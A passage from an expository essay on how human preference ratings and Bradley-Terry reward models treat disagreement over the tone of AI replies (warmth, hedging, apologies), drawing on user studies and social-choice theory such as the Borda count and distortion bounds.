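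An experiment by the same researchers comes closer to isolating tone. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on 500 pairs in which the preferred reply was the less human-like one. They compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts where the new answer sounded noticeably less human. Three people from a pool of 492 recruited in the United States judged each pair of answers. The judges preferred the less human-like answer on 40 percent of prompts and the original on 36 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

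As the previous section showed, a nearly even vote is ambiguous, but here some participants explained their choices. One preferred an answer because it was "more human and friendly". Another complained of "bestie vibes" in a reply that called a question about the blue sky a great one. A third objected to an answer that said sorry to a parent after a death in the family, saying that an AI does not feel anything. These participants understood the task and cared about the result, and the last objection in particular sounds like a settled view. However, they were commenting on different conversations, and each participant judged only five pairs.

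### Experiments with friendly, direct and polite chatbots

Preference datasets contain whatever tone the models happened to produce. In an experiment, researchers can assign tone at random, which makes it much easier to tell whether tone itself affects people's preferences.

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked 470 participants in the United States to find an embassy on a map of a fictional city. A friendly chatbot gave directions to 155 of them, a direct chatbot to 157, and the other 158 got written instructions. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and described the same route. On a satisfaction scale from 19 to 133, the friendly chatbot scored 101.9 and the direct one 95.9, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to moderate. The friendly chatbot's users also found the embassy more often (76 percent against 62 percent), but the people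 with written instructions did best.

The chatbots differed mainly in tone, but the friendly one was also instructed to give local tips and to repeat the route patiently if the user got confused. The other was instructed to be "direct, brief, curt, and to the point". Repeating the route may explain some of the friendly chatbot's extra success.

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) studied unwelcome advice. Its 158 participants imagined planning something that went against their own good intentions, such as ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and a chatbot based on GPT-4o tried to talk them out of it. Each participant used one of three versions of the chatbot. The direct one gave orders ("You should not buy a new larger television"), the polite one made tentative suggestions, and the third often said "um" and "hmm" and let slip a blunt opinion before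 correcting itself.

| Average rating | Direct (51 people) | Polite (55) | Blurting (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite style did much better than the direct one on anger (d = 0.70), threat to freedom (d = 0.77) and persuasiveness (d = 0.81). In written answers, 33 percent of responses to the polite chatbot described an intention to change plans, against 11 percent for the direct chatbot. Part of this gap must be due to the direct chatbot giving orders while the polite one made suggestions, a difference that goes beyond tone. The polite messages also used "perhaps" and "might" heavily, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of courtesy from that of hedging.

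The comments were less uniform than the averages. Many people found the polite chatbot considerate and supportive, but others called it bland, patronising or too soft, and one said that it "wasn't forceful enough". Comments on the blurting chatbot, the most informal of the three, differed most sharply. Some participants likened it to a funny, sarcastic friend, while others found it rude and snarky. One was annoyed that it was "trying so hard to convey a human emotion". However, its ratings were not unusually spread out, which suggests that the style did not truly polarise people. The standard deviation of anger was 1.06 for the blurting chatbot and 1.12 for the direct one, and for persuasiveness it was 1.09 and 1.06.

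Each person in both experiments encountered only one style, which limits what we can learn about individuals from the results. A 6-point average gain in satisfaction could mean that friendliness raised every user's satisfaction by 6 points, or that it raised satisfaction by 12 points for three quarters of users and lowered it by 12 for the rest. An average effect of zero is also ambiguous. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay raters gave emotional support average helpfulness scores of 2.73 when it was written in a default manner, 2.87 when friend-like and 2.78 when therapist-like, which could reflect either indifference or opposed tastes.

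### The case for opposite valence on warmth

Sorting users into obvious groups, such as by age or gender, has revealed little sign of opposing camps on warmth. Cheng and colleagues found no significant differences in PRISM by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. In the embassy experiment, friendliness raised women's satisfaction by about 7 points and men's by 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Derner and colleagues advise against assigning a tone by gender. Community Alignment's raters did differ by age, gender and education in their preferences between prose and lists. The group difference most closely related to warmth was between men and women, over advice about well-being and relaxation.

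Personality might be a better guide to who likes friendly replies. In the workshop paper *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences in Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, more extraverted people were less drawn to them. But this finding comes from 162 choices by ten people, and the paper tested six traits against nine style features, so a few striking results would be likely by chance. The paper also compared replies with similar meanings in three larger datasets. Friendliness raised a reply's odds of winning by 29 percent in one dataset and had no significant effect in the other two.

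Failing to find groups does not show that individuals agree. Ana and Carla could be the same age and sex and equally outgoing.

The written comments are strong evidence that some people dislike warmth that others enjoy, even within one pool of American participants. Almost nothing is known about how many people dislike it or how much they mind. The only estimate based on individual slopes suggests that people split nearly evenly but have very mild preferences, and it comes from a dataset in which tone barely varied. The experiments that found strong average effects could not detect a dissenting minority.

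Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could rewrite replies so that only the warmth changed, keep the kind of situation constant, and have each rater judge a hundred varied pairs. They could then estimate each rater's slope to within about 0.4 either way, which is precise enough to show that Carla, at −1, really prefers the plain version. It would not be precise enough to show whether a slope as small as 0.1 or 0.2 is positive or negative, and most people's slopes may be that small.

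## Disagreement over hedging and apology

Unlike warmth, hedges and apologies convey information as well as tone. "Probably" suggests that an answer may be wrong, and "I'm sorry" suggests that the previous answer was wrong. A rater's choice can therefore depend on whether that information is true and useful, as well as on how the reply sounds.

### Informative and evasive hedges

Informative hedges express real uncertainty, so an assistant that uses them is wrong more often when it hedges than when it doesn't. With evasive hedges, the assistant avoids committing to an answer whether or not it has any doubt.

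Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about spreadsheets and hedges 20 of its answers. It gets 76 of the 80 unhedged answers right but only 6 of the hedged ones. A user gains a point for acting on a right answer, loses a point for acting on a wrong one, and gets nothing for looking the answer up elsewhere. Acting on every answer earns 82 − 18 = 64 points, while looking up the hedged ones raises the total to 72. If the assistant were right just as often but hedged 20 answers at random, looking those up would lower the expected total to about 51, because most of them would have been right.

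A rater who sees one pair of replies and cannot check the answers cannot tell whether an assistant's hedges are informative or evasive. If the replies give different answers, the plain one is more likely to be correct when hedges are informative, and at least as likely when they are evasive. If both replies give the same answer, the hedge makes one of them longer and less definite, and the rater never sees when it saves a user from a mistake. So even a rater who values honesty about doubt has some reason to pick the plain reply.

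Raters who can check whether an answer is right would choose differently from those who can't. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) argues that a reward model should rank plain right answers first, then hedged right answers, then hedged wrong answers, and plain wrong answers last. It found that current reward models still rank plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. If a hedge should count against a right answer and in favour of a wrong one, raters with identical tastes could split over "I think it should probably add up column D" because some believe that column D is right and others doubt it.

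### Raters' dislike of hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an early open reward model, and the raters' choices it was trained on, were biased against uncertainty. They had the model score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of X?", using 30 common phrasings, including "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged statements predicts that raters would pick the plain one 99.7 percent of the time.

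The choices in the reward model's four training datasets were far less lopsided. Hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of the chosen replies and 5.02 percent of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly rarer in chosen replies (2.72 percent against 2.95). In direct comparisons, plain replies won 9 percent more often than emphatic ones, and hedged replies won 9 percent less often than plain ones. Raters therefore mildly disliked hedges but did not favour emphatic certainty. The reward model's much larger gaps may partly reflect the artificial test, which varied only the phrasing.

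One of the team's experiments suggests that emphasis such as "I'm sure" did not help because plain statements already sound certain. Twenty-five people saw obscure questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an assistant's answer, then decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on the answer nearly 90 percent of the time when the opening was emphatic, and about as often when it was plain. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

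Hedges that raters vote against can still be very useful. New participants completed 50 rounds of a scored version of the task, with feedback after each round and the same points as in the spreadsheet example. When the assistant hedged its wrong answers and sounded sure of its right ones, people made the correct decision 97 percent of the time. Another group saw five confidently wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and its accuracy was still only 86 percent in rounds where the assistant's confidence matched its correctness. A group that saw five needless hedges instead recovered to 98 percent. Confident mistakes did more lasting damage to accuracy than needless caution. Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones, which probably raised all the figures.

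These benefits depend on where the hedges appear. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedges placed exactly on an AI partner's wrong turns cut people's acceptance of those turns from 59 to 34 percent, with no significant effect on correct turns. When the partner hedged according to its own measure of uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct turns. Acceptance then fell by about 16 points on the errors it flagged and by 18 points on correct turns, but neither change was statistically significant. A rater who has seen many hedges placed this way might reasonably learn to ignore or dislike them.

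If nearly all raters dislike hedges, a reward model that penalises hedging has learned their shared bias, and averaging did not cause the penalty. Training on Ana's choices alone, or on Carla's alone, would produce the same penalty. Averaging matters only if some raters like hedges and are outnumbered.

### Admitting doubt and avoiding the question

Raters penalise evasion much more heavily than admissions of doubt in the LM Arena votes that Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Feedback Forensics*. A language model read pairs of replies and marked which one showed more of a given trait, or neither. The researchers then compared its marks with the raters' choices, using this measure:

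strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model found a difference on the trait. Since chance agreement here is one half, Cohen's kappa (κ) equals 2a − 1, where a is how often the reply with more of the trait won. Strength runs from −1 to 1 and is close to zero if a trait is rare or does not predict choices.

In 10,000 LM Arena conversations, making more confident statements had a strength of +0.10, admitting limits or uncertainty −0.05, and an avoidant tone −0.07. The last two numbers look similar but arise in different ways. Admissions of doubt distinguished the replies in 27 percent of pairs and had a modest effect on the vote, while avoidance distinguished them in only 11 percent but usually decided it. Converting κ back into win rates brings out the difference, and allows a comparison with the other two datasets that the team analysed:

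| Reply with more of the trait | Wins in LM Arena | Wins in PRISM | Wins in MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident statements | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Admitting limits or uncertainty | 41% | 48% | 53% |
| Avoidant tone | 17% | 41% | 49% |

Confident replies won by a similar margin in every dataset. Admitting doubt clearly hurt a reply's chances only in LM Arena, and even there the reply that admitted more doubt won two times in five. Avoidance did far worse in LM Arena, where it overlaps with refusing to answer, and refusals won only about one time in eight. This fits Movva and colleagues' finding that voters on the same site heavily penalized cautious, noncommittal framing.

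The win rates do not isolate the effect of phrasing, because the language model also tended to mark the more confident reply as more factually correct, and raters may have been choosing accuracy. One of the researchers checked some of the model's marks by hand. When the researcher and the model both marked a difference in confidence, they agreed on which reply was more confident 80 percent of the time. The check did not cover admissions of uncertainty.

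Findeis and colleagues also found that the preferred tone depends on the writing task. Among LM Arena users, formal language had a strength of +0.14 for résumés and cover letters but −0.08 for professional emails. Personal pronouns counted against an email (−0.10) but in favour of a song (+0.07), while brevity counted in favour of an email (+0.10) but against a song (−0.12). Because all of these votes come from one site, they are better evidence that taste depends on the situation than the reversals between Reddit and PRISM are, though people who request songs may differ from people who request emails. Hedging was not among the five traits that varied most across the three tasks, but its strength could still have differed by up to 0.17, which is enough to change sign.

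### A possible minority who like hedges

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) provides the best evidence that some people like hedges. Fradkin, Si and Zervas fitted a model related to the random-slope model to 115,396 LM Arena votes, controlling for each reply's length, formatting, source model, and accuracy as judged by another language model. Tentative hedging had a mean slope of −0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across users. A second feature, which they call "assertive hedging", had a mean slope of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.41.

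If users' tastes are normally distributed, as assumed in the model, 37 percent of users like tentative hedging and 45 percent like assertive hedging. Most of these tastes are mild. If two replies were otherwise equal, a user whose taste for tentative hedging is one standard deviation above the mean would pick the tentative reply 55 percent of the time, and a user one standard deviation below the mean would pick it 40 percent of the time.

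Fradkin and colleagues treated each vote as if it came from a different person, so they never observed anyone's taste directly. They inferred the spread in tastes from how well accuracy and other qualities predicted the votes. If people differ widely over hedges, those qualities will predict the vote less well in pairs where only one reply hedges. The same pattern would appear if each user wanted hedges in some conversations and not in others, and the researchers acknowledge that this may explain part of the spread. It could also appear if everyone liked informative hedges and disliked evasive ones, since one label covers both. The estimated spread for tentative hedging is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.14.

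Together, the studies show that many raters dislike evasion and that raters on average dislike admitted doubt, though less strongly. A sizeable minority may well welcome admitted doubt, but nobody has yet shown that the same people consistently choose hedged answers when the question and the evidence stay the same.

### What an apology tells the user

An apology is a weak sign that an assistant has changed its answer, although an apology for an error should mean that it has, as in reply A. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged answers from 14 language models with objections such as "That's completely false" and collected 32,340 replies. A third of the replies apologised, and 59 percent of those kept the original claim. Their totals imply that replies without an apology kept it about 68 percent of the time, so an apology should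 hardly affect a user's guess about whether the answer has changed, and the user has to read the rest of the reply to find out. Some of these apologies were reasonable, since an assistant can regret a user's frustration while keeping a correct answer, such as the capital of the United Kingdom.

### Three apologies for three errors

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered experiment, provides the most detailed evidence on what people want from an apology. Its 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a fictional user pointed it out. They then chose between two apologies, each with the same correction.

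There were three mistakes. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking because of a time zone, invented a citation for Alice's research, or suggested nursing and teaching to Alice after she had said that she liked problem solving and teamwork. For each mistake, the researchers wrote three apologies:

- The rote apology was just "I'm sorry", followed by the correction.
- The explanatory apology added a cause, such as having overlooked the time zone, or biases in the training data.
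- The empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and described the effect on the user, such as confusion over the booking or wasted research time.

Each participant compared every pair of apologies for every mistake. The researchers ranked the apologies with the Bradley-Terry model:

| Mistake | Ranking, best first | Differences that were statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
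| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |
| Gender bias | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic over each of the others |
| All three combined | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |

The rankings don't show the large minorities who disagreed with them. The paper's percentages for participants' reasons imply how often each apology won across all three mistakes. In the next table, the percentages in the last two columns are shares of the times participants chose or rejected that apology.

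| Apology | Comparisons won | Main reasons for choosing it | Main reasons for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | 533 of 888 (60%) | Liked having an explanation (51%) | Unnecessary information (19%), excuses or shifting blame (12%) |
| Empathic | 432 of 884 (49%) | Acknowledged the effect on the user (26%), sincere and warm (25%) | Unnecessary information (14%), insincere about the effect (4%) |
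| Rote | 373 of 904 (41%) | Short and direct (61%), good enough (16%) | Did not acknowledge the error (4%), insincere (3%) |

An assistant that always used the winning explanatory apology would go against people's choice in 40 percent of comparisons. Even the least popular apology won 40 percent of the time. In the bias scenario, the empathic apology beat the explanatory one (p = 0.001), probably by around 60 to 40.

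The reversal in that scenario came fairly clearly from what each explanation covered. Alice learned what had gone wrong from the explanation about the time zone, whereas some participants saw the explanation about biased training data as an excuse.

### Opposed tastes in apologies

Some participants do seem to judge the same wording in opposite ways. Some called the empathic wording sincere and warm, while others found it patronising, grovelling or falsely emotional, although each of these complaints accounted for only 2 or 3 percent of the rejections of that wording.

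Ashktorab and colleagues also found that participants who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, while those who did not were more likely to choose the rote one. Their estimates imply that someone who scored 6 out of 7 for enjoying such conversation would choose the empathic apology about 56 percent of the time, and someone who scored 2 about 42 percent. People who wanted to understand and control chatbots tended to prefer explanations. These differences are modest, and the researchers tested several traits against each apology. Their regressions also appear to have treated repeated choices by the same person as independent, which would make the results less certain than the p-values suggest.

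Different readings of the situation could account for part of the split. When asked about the gender bias, participants called it a minor error in 40 percent of comments and a major one in 19 percent. One participant thought that Alice was "overly sensitive", and another saw "blatant sexism". These two might agree about how to apologise for an offence they both considered serious.

The experiment gives little support to the idea that people dislike chatbot apologies because a machine cannot be sorry. Participants who thought chatbots less capable of understanding feelings or telling right from wrong were, if anything, more likely to choose the empathic apology. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots cannot make the most serious kind of apology, but also that many users may not experience a chatbot's apology as empty.

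Carla, who prefers reply B, wants the correction alone, but every version in the experiment includes an apology. The rote apology comes closest, and most people who chose it praised its brevity, but they may have been happy with a short "I'm sorry". Participants were also judging an apology owed to Alice rather than to themselves. The evidence shows that the best kind of apology depends on the mistake, and suggests that people also have opposed tastes in apologies. It doesn't show how many people would prefer no apology.

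### Repeated apologies

People's reactions to a single apology are also weak evidence of how they react to the tenth. Most evidence on repeated apologies comes from experiments with robots. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews this work and notes that apologies, explanations and promises do less to restore confidence in a robot's ability and integrity as its failures accumulate. In a study covered by the World Economic Forum in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023), no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully repaired people's trust after three mistakes.

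This decline probably has more to do with what users learn from the repeated failure than with tone. A full apology normally includes a commitment to do better, and another failure is evidence that the commitment was empty. Users who love warm apologies and users who merely tolerate them could both lose patience for that reason.

Fixing the problem seems to help more than apologizing alone. In experiments from *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), detailed explanations restored trust better than generic acknowledgements, and robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored more trust than those that waited for permission. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected its own error changed users' beliefs as effectively as an outside source did, and self-correction was the only approach that did not damage the chatbot's credibility.

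Users may also object to apologies when nothing has gone wrong. In a log from *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), a user asks a booking system, "why are you apologising?" The system answers that it is a bot programmed to apologise even without a reason. The paper lists this exchange as a failure, but one log cannot show how many users mind.

A rater who compares two replies to a single complaint may never see the assistant apologise too often. The same rater could prefer the reply that apologises and still be tired of the assistant's apologies after using it for a week.

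## What a single score learns when raters pull in opposite directions

Suppose two replies to the same message differ only in warmth, which some raters like and others dislike. The reward model then has only one quantity to fit, the gap w between the warm reply's score and the plain reply's.

### Two groups and one weight

Let a share p of the raters value the warmth at +b and the rest at −c, in the units of the reward. If each rater chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the warm reply's share of the vote is

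V = p × σ(b) + (1 − p) × σ(−c)

As in the earlier example of ten raters, the best fit makes the predicted probability equal the vote, because the slope of the average loss, σ(w) − V, is zero there:

w = log(V / (1 − V))

The learned weight is the log-odds of the pooled vote, and the raters' values affect it only through V. The table compares this weight with the average utility of the warmth across raters.

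| Raters | Vote for the warm reply | Learned weight w | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% at +2, 50% at −2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% at +2, 40% at −2 | 57.6% | +0.31 | +0.4 |
| 70% at +1, 30% at −4 | 51.7% | +0.07 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the two groups' preferences cancel out. Every rater feels strongly about warmth and picks their favourite 88 percent of the time, yet the model learns the same weight for warmth as it would from raters who did not care about it.

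In the second row, both groups feel equally strongly, so the larger one determines the sign of the weight. The minority reduces the weight, which would be 2 if everyone liked the warmth, but the score still rewards a tone that 40 percent of raters dislike.

In the third row the score loses information about intensity. The warmth does more harm than good on average, and the model still learns to reward it slightly. Subtracting one half from the vote shows why:

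V − ½ = p × (σ(b) − ½) − (1 − p) × (σ(c) − ½)

Each rater pulls the vote by σ(strength) − ½, which is always less than one half. A rater with a strength of 1 pulls by 0.23 and a rater with a strength of 4 pulls by 0.48, so a preference four times as strong has only about twice the pull. The 70 percent with a strength of 1 pull by a total of 0.162, and the 30 percent with a strength of 4 pull by a total of 0.145 in the opposite direction. The 30 percent could never pull by more than 0.15, so they would lose even if they valued the warmth at −100.

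The majority does not always prevail, because very mild preferences have little effect on the vote. If 55 percent of raters value warmth at +0.2 and 45 percent value it at −3, the warm reply gets only 32 percent of the vote, so the minority prevails.

The distortion comes from raters with strong tastes, so it also disappears when everyone's tastes are weak. In that case σ(x) − ½ is close to x/4, and each rater's pull on the learned weight is proportional to the strength of their taste. With 70 percent of raters at +0.1 and 30 percent at −0.4, which is the third row at a tenth of the size, the learned weight and the average utility are both −0.05. If most people's feelings about warmth are as mild as the Community Alignment estimates suggest, a single score may represent their average quite well.

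Developers can make majority rule much harsher by recording only the majority's choice for each pair, which Halpern and colleagues note many prominent projects do. The 57.6 percent vote in the second row then becomes unanimous, and no finite weight fits it. The weight keeps growing until regularisation or the end of training stops it, which helps explain why reward models produce such large score gaps on contested pairs.

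### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the general theory for real datasets, which contain many replies and many reasons for disagreement. The utility of a reply a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, including the rater's passing moods. Given z, the rater always picks the reply with the higher utility, so all the randomness in the votes comes from z. The reward model can learn only from p(a, b), the share of all choices between a and b that go to a.

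Their main theorem concerns a reward model that can give every reply any score and trains on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Such a model ranks replies by their Borda count. The proof extends the calculation for two replies. At the lowest loss, the slope with respect to each reply's score must be zero, and (leaving aside a small regularisation term) this means that

sum over other replies c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over other replies c of p(a, c)

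The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for reply a, and the right side is the number the reply actually gets, which determines its Borda count. Predicted wins rise with a reply's score, so a reply with more actual wins must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rank players in tournaments.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three replies that shows how the Borda count can differ from other ways of choosing. Here the replies are a lavishly warm one, a friendly one and a flat one:

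| Reply | Utility to raters | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavish | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| Friendly | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Flat | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The lavish reply has the highest average utility and beats each of the others with 60 percent of the vote. The friendly reply still gets the top score, because it beats the flat one with 90 percent. The lavish reply is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to select such an option.

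If the flat reply had not been in the data, the lavish one would have come first. The order of two replies can therefore depend on what else the raters compared, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which raising a third reply's share of the sampled alternatives from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. The paper also tests this on 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, using estimates of how much different groups of respondents valued each answer. Changing how often each answer would appear in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. A developer who sampled more curt replies could change how the reward model ranks warm ones, even if the raters' preferences stayed the same.

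The Borda count does keep some information about intensity. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it equals a reply's average percentile across raters. Carla lowers a warm reply's count more by ranking it below nine tenths of the alternatives than by ranking it just below the middle. But if she ranks it last, the count is the same whether she finds it slightly worse than the next reply or unbearable.

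### Shared tastes and dominant groups

Pooling is harmless where raters agree. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies raters who have different goals but all object to unsafe behaviour. If that objection outweighs their goals, every rater prefers any safe option to any unsafe one, and the pooled score ranks the safe options higher too. The same should hold for tone. If nearly everyone dislikes evasive answers, the pooled score will penalise them however much raters disagree about warmth.

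Lin and Brown also work out how much of the data one group must contribute for the pooled score to match its ranking. Their threshold applies to raters who always pick the option they prefer. With two options, the group needs more than half of the data. With more options it may need much more, because the other raters can rank the group's favourite last. In the worst case the threshold is (n − 1)/n for n options, or 90 percent for ten. The researchers also trained a reward model for simulated robots on data in which the majority had contributed ten times as much as the others. The model kept the shared preference for safety but over-rewarded what the majority liked.

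A real reward model can get even unanimous preferences wrong, because it applies the same parameters to every reply and so cannot set each reply's score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that scores replies by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two replies in the opposite order to every rater. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may get the unanimous one wrong. The Borda theorem is therefore exact only for an idealised model that can score each reply independently.

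### When the score matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when hidden context acts like random noise that is independent between replies and has the same distribution for each.

The proof compares two replies, a and b, where a has the higher average utility. Both have the same amount of noise, so a beats any third reply at least as often as b does. In a direct comparison, the difference between the two noise terms is equally likely to favour either reply, so a wins more than half the time. Reply a therefore has the higher Borda count. Noise from careless clicks and passing moods may fit the equal-noise condition reasonably well.

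Opposed tastes in tone do not fit it, because the noise is distributed differently for different replies. In the third row of the first table, raters agree about the plain reply, so its utility does not vary. The warm reply's utility is 1.5 above its average for 70 percent of raters and 3.5 below it for the rest. The noise is also not independent between replies, because a second warm reply would please and annoy the same people as the first.

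When the condition fails, the score can still have the right sign. If tastes for warmth are spread symmetrically around their average, as in the random-slope model's normal distribution, most raters will prefer a warm reply to a plain one exactly when the average taste for warmth is positive. In the earlier example where 31 percent of raters dislike a feature, the score is still positive, which matches the average taste. The sign can be wrong only if tastes are lopsided, with many people who mildly like warmth and a few who can't stand it, or the reverse. The available estimates for warmth and hedging assume a normal distribution, so we can't use them to tell whether tastes are lopsided.

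### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

A better training formula would not solve the problem. In the third row, 70 percent of raters value warmth at +1 and 30 percent at −4, and the warm reply gets 51.7 percent of the vote. It would get the same share if every rater valued warmth at +0.07, but the average utility is negative in the first crowd and positive in the second. Any method that uses only anonymous votes must give the same answer for both crowds, so it will be wrong about one of them.

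Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with an even simpler pair of crowds, in which raters always pick the reply they prefer. In one crowd, half the raters value reply b at +3 relative to reply a, and half value it at −1. In the other, the values are +1 and −3. Both crowds split their votes evenly, but b is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Halpern and colleagues point out that the same difficulty arises for every formula that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities, except a straight line. With a straight line, the raters' average probability would reveal their average utility. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so it compresses strong preferences more than weak ones.

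*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that, with a limited number of votes, no method can be guaranteed to get the order right more often than chance. If we add indifferent people to the raters from the third row until the original raters make up only 1 percent of the total, and multiply the original raters' utilities by 100, the average is still −0.5, but the vote for the warm reply falls to 50.2 percent. Adding more indifferent people and scaling the utilities to match brings the vote as close to 50 percent as we like. We can do the same to a crowd with an average of +0.5. For any fixed number of votes, enough dilution makes the votes of both crowds look like coin tosses, and no algorithm can tell which crowd is which.

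The proof depends on a few people with extremely strong preferences, which is not a realistic picture of how people feel about apologies. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) limits each rater's utility to between 0 and 1 and examines how bad the result can be. Its measure, distortion, is a worst-case comparison between the best possible average utility and the average utility that a method achieves.

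The third row fits this framework. The 70 percent assign 0.25 to the warm reply and 0 to the plain one, while the 30 percent assign 0 to the warm reply and 1 to the plain one. The Bradley-Terry formula multiplies each gap by a sharpness of 4. The warm reply averages 0.175 and the plain one 0.3, so a method that picks the warm reply gets an average value 1.7 times smaller than the best available.

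According to Halpern and colleagues, the worst-case distortion of ordinary reward learning grows at least in proportion to the sharpness and at most with its square. No method that gets one anonymous comparison from each rater can keep the worst-case distortion from growing at about half the sharpness. The losses are larger with sharp raters because their choices reveal less about how strongly they prefer one reply to another. Someone who picks the plain reply 98 percent of the time and someone who picks it every time look almost the same, though one may care far more than the other.

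### What more information about raters can recover

Knowing the raters' types makes it possible to recover the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes a method in which one rater of every type judges each pair, and training uses only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose one Ana and one Carla compare replies A and B many times. Ana values A's tone at +2 and Carla values it at −1, so they agree on A in 23.7 percent of comparisons and on B in 8.7 percent. The ratio of these percentages is 2.72, and its natural logarithm is 1, which is the sum of their utilities. Dividing by two gives the correct average of 0.5. Pooling their votes anonymously would have given a weight of 0.30.

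This method must discard the 68 percent of cases in which Ana and Carla disagree. The waste seems hard to avoid. The paper proves that, with more than three types of rater, any loss function that reliably finds the best average by training the assistant directly must ignore every disagreement. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging their scores would use all the data but take more computation.

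The paper tested the approach on conversations from HH-RLHF, with three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model matched the true average preference on 89.6 percent of test pairs, and one trained only on pairs where the raters agreed reached 93.9 percent. The gain is modest, and the simulation assumed that the developers knew each rater's type.

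Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater can be enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, under certain assumptions about how that distribution is structured.

### Disagreement that the prompt explains

The calculations so far assume that all raters face the same message. A reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to score warmth highly in a reply to someone who is grieving but not in a reply to a question about a formula. A single score can therefore fit the preferences of Dana, who wants warmth only in the first case. The formula for w applies separately to each kind of prompt, and the model averages only the disagreement that the prompt doesn't account for.

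Siththaranjan and colleagues wanted to show what happens when a reward model is trained on two conflicting objectives, so they used HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. But the prompts in the two parts were different enough that the reward models learned to score each kind by its own standard. To create a real conflict, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective.

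A prompt may give some evidence of a person's taste in tone. Suppose that 80 percent of people who write anxious messages about spreadsheets like warmth, that 30 percent of people who write terse ones do, and that everyone's preference for or against warmth has a strength of 2. If the two kinds of message are equally common, a reward model that used one weight on warmth for both would learn +0.15. A model with a separate weight for each would learn +0.99 for anxious messages and −0.63 for terse ones. Far more people would then get the tone they like, although one anxious writer in five would still get warmth they don't want.

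This works only if the rater wrote the message or judges the replies on the writer's behalf. When contractors judge replies to a stranger's message by their own taste, the message's anxious wording doesn't indicate whether a particular contractor likes warmth. Ana and Carla may be rating replies to the same message about a spreadsheet, in which case nothing in the prompt distinguishes them.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treats a prompt as a partial description of what the user intends, so raters have to guess the rest. For instance, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. The paper cites studies in which raters agreed on only about 65 percent of comparisons. It also introduces a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which the preferred reply reverses when the context changes.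 GPT-4 Turbo generated the examples for this purpose, so they show that reversals are easy to construct, but not how common they are.

Pitis and colleagues prove that a reward model's error is at most the sum of two parts, one from misjudging replies when the context is known and one from guessing the context wrongly. If Ana and Carla disagree because they imagine different users, adding a sentence about the user would remove most of the second part. If they have different tastes, the missing context is a description of Ana or Carla, so more detail about the spreadsheet won't help.

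### Counting votes or weighing intensity

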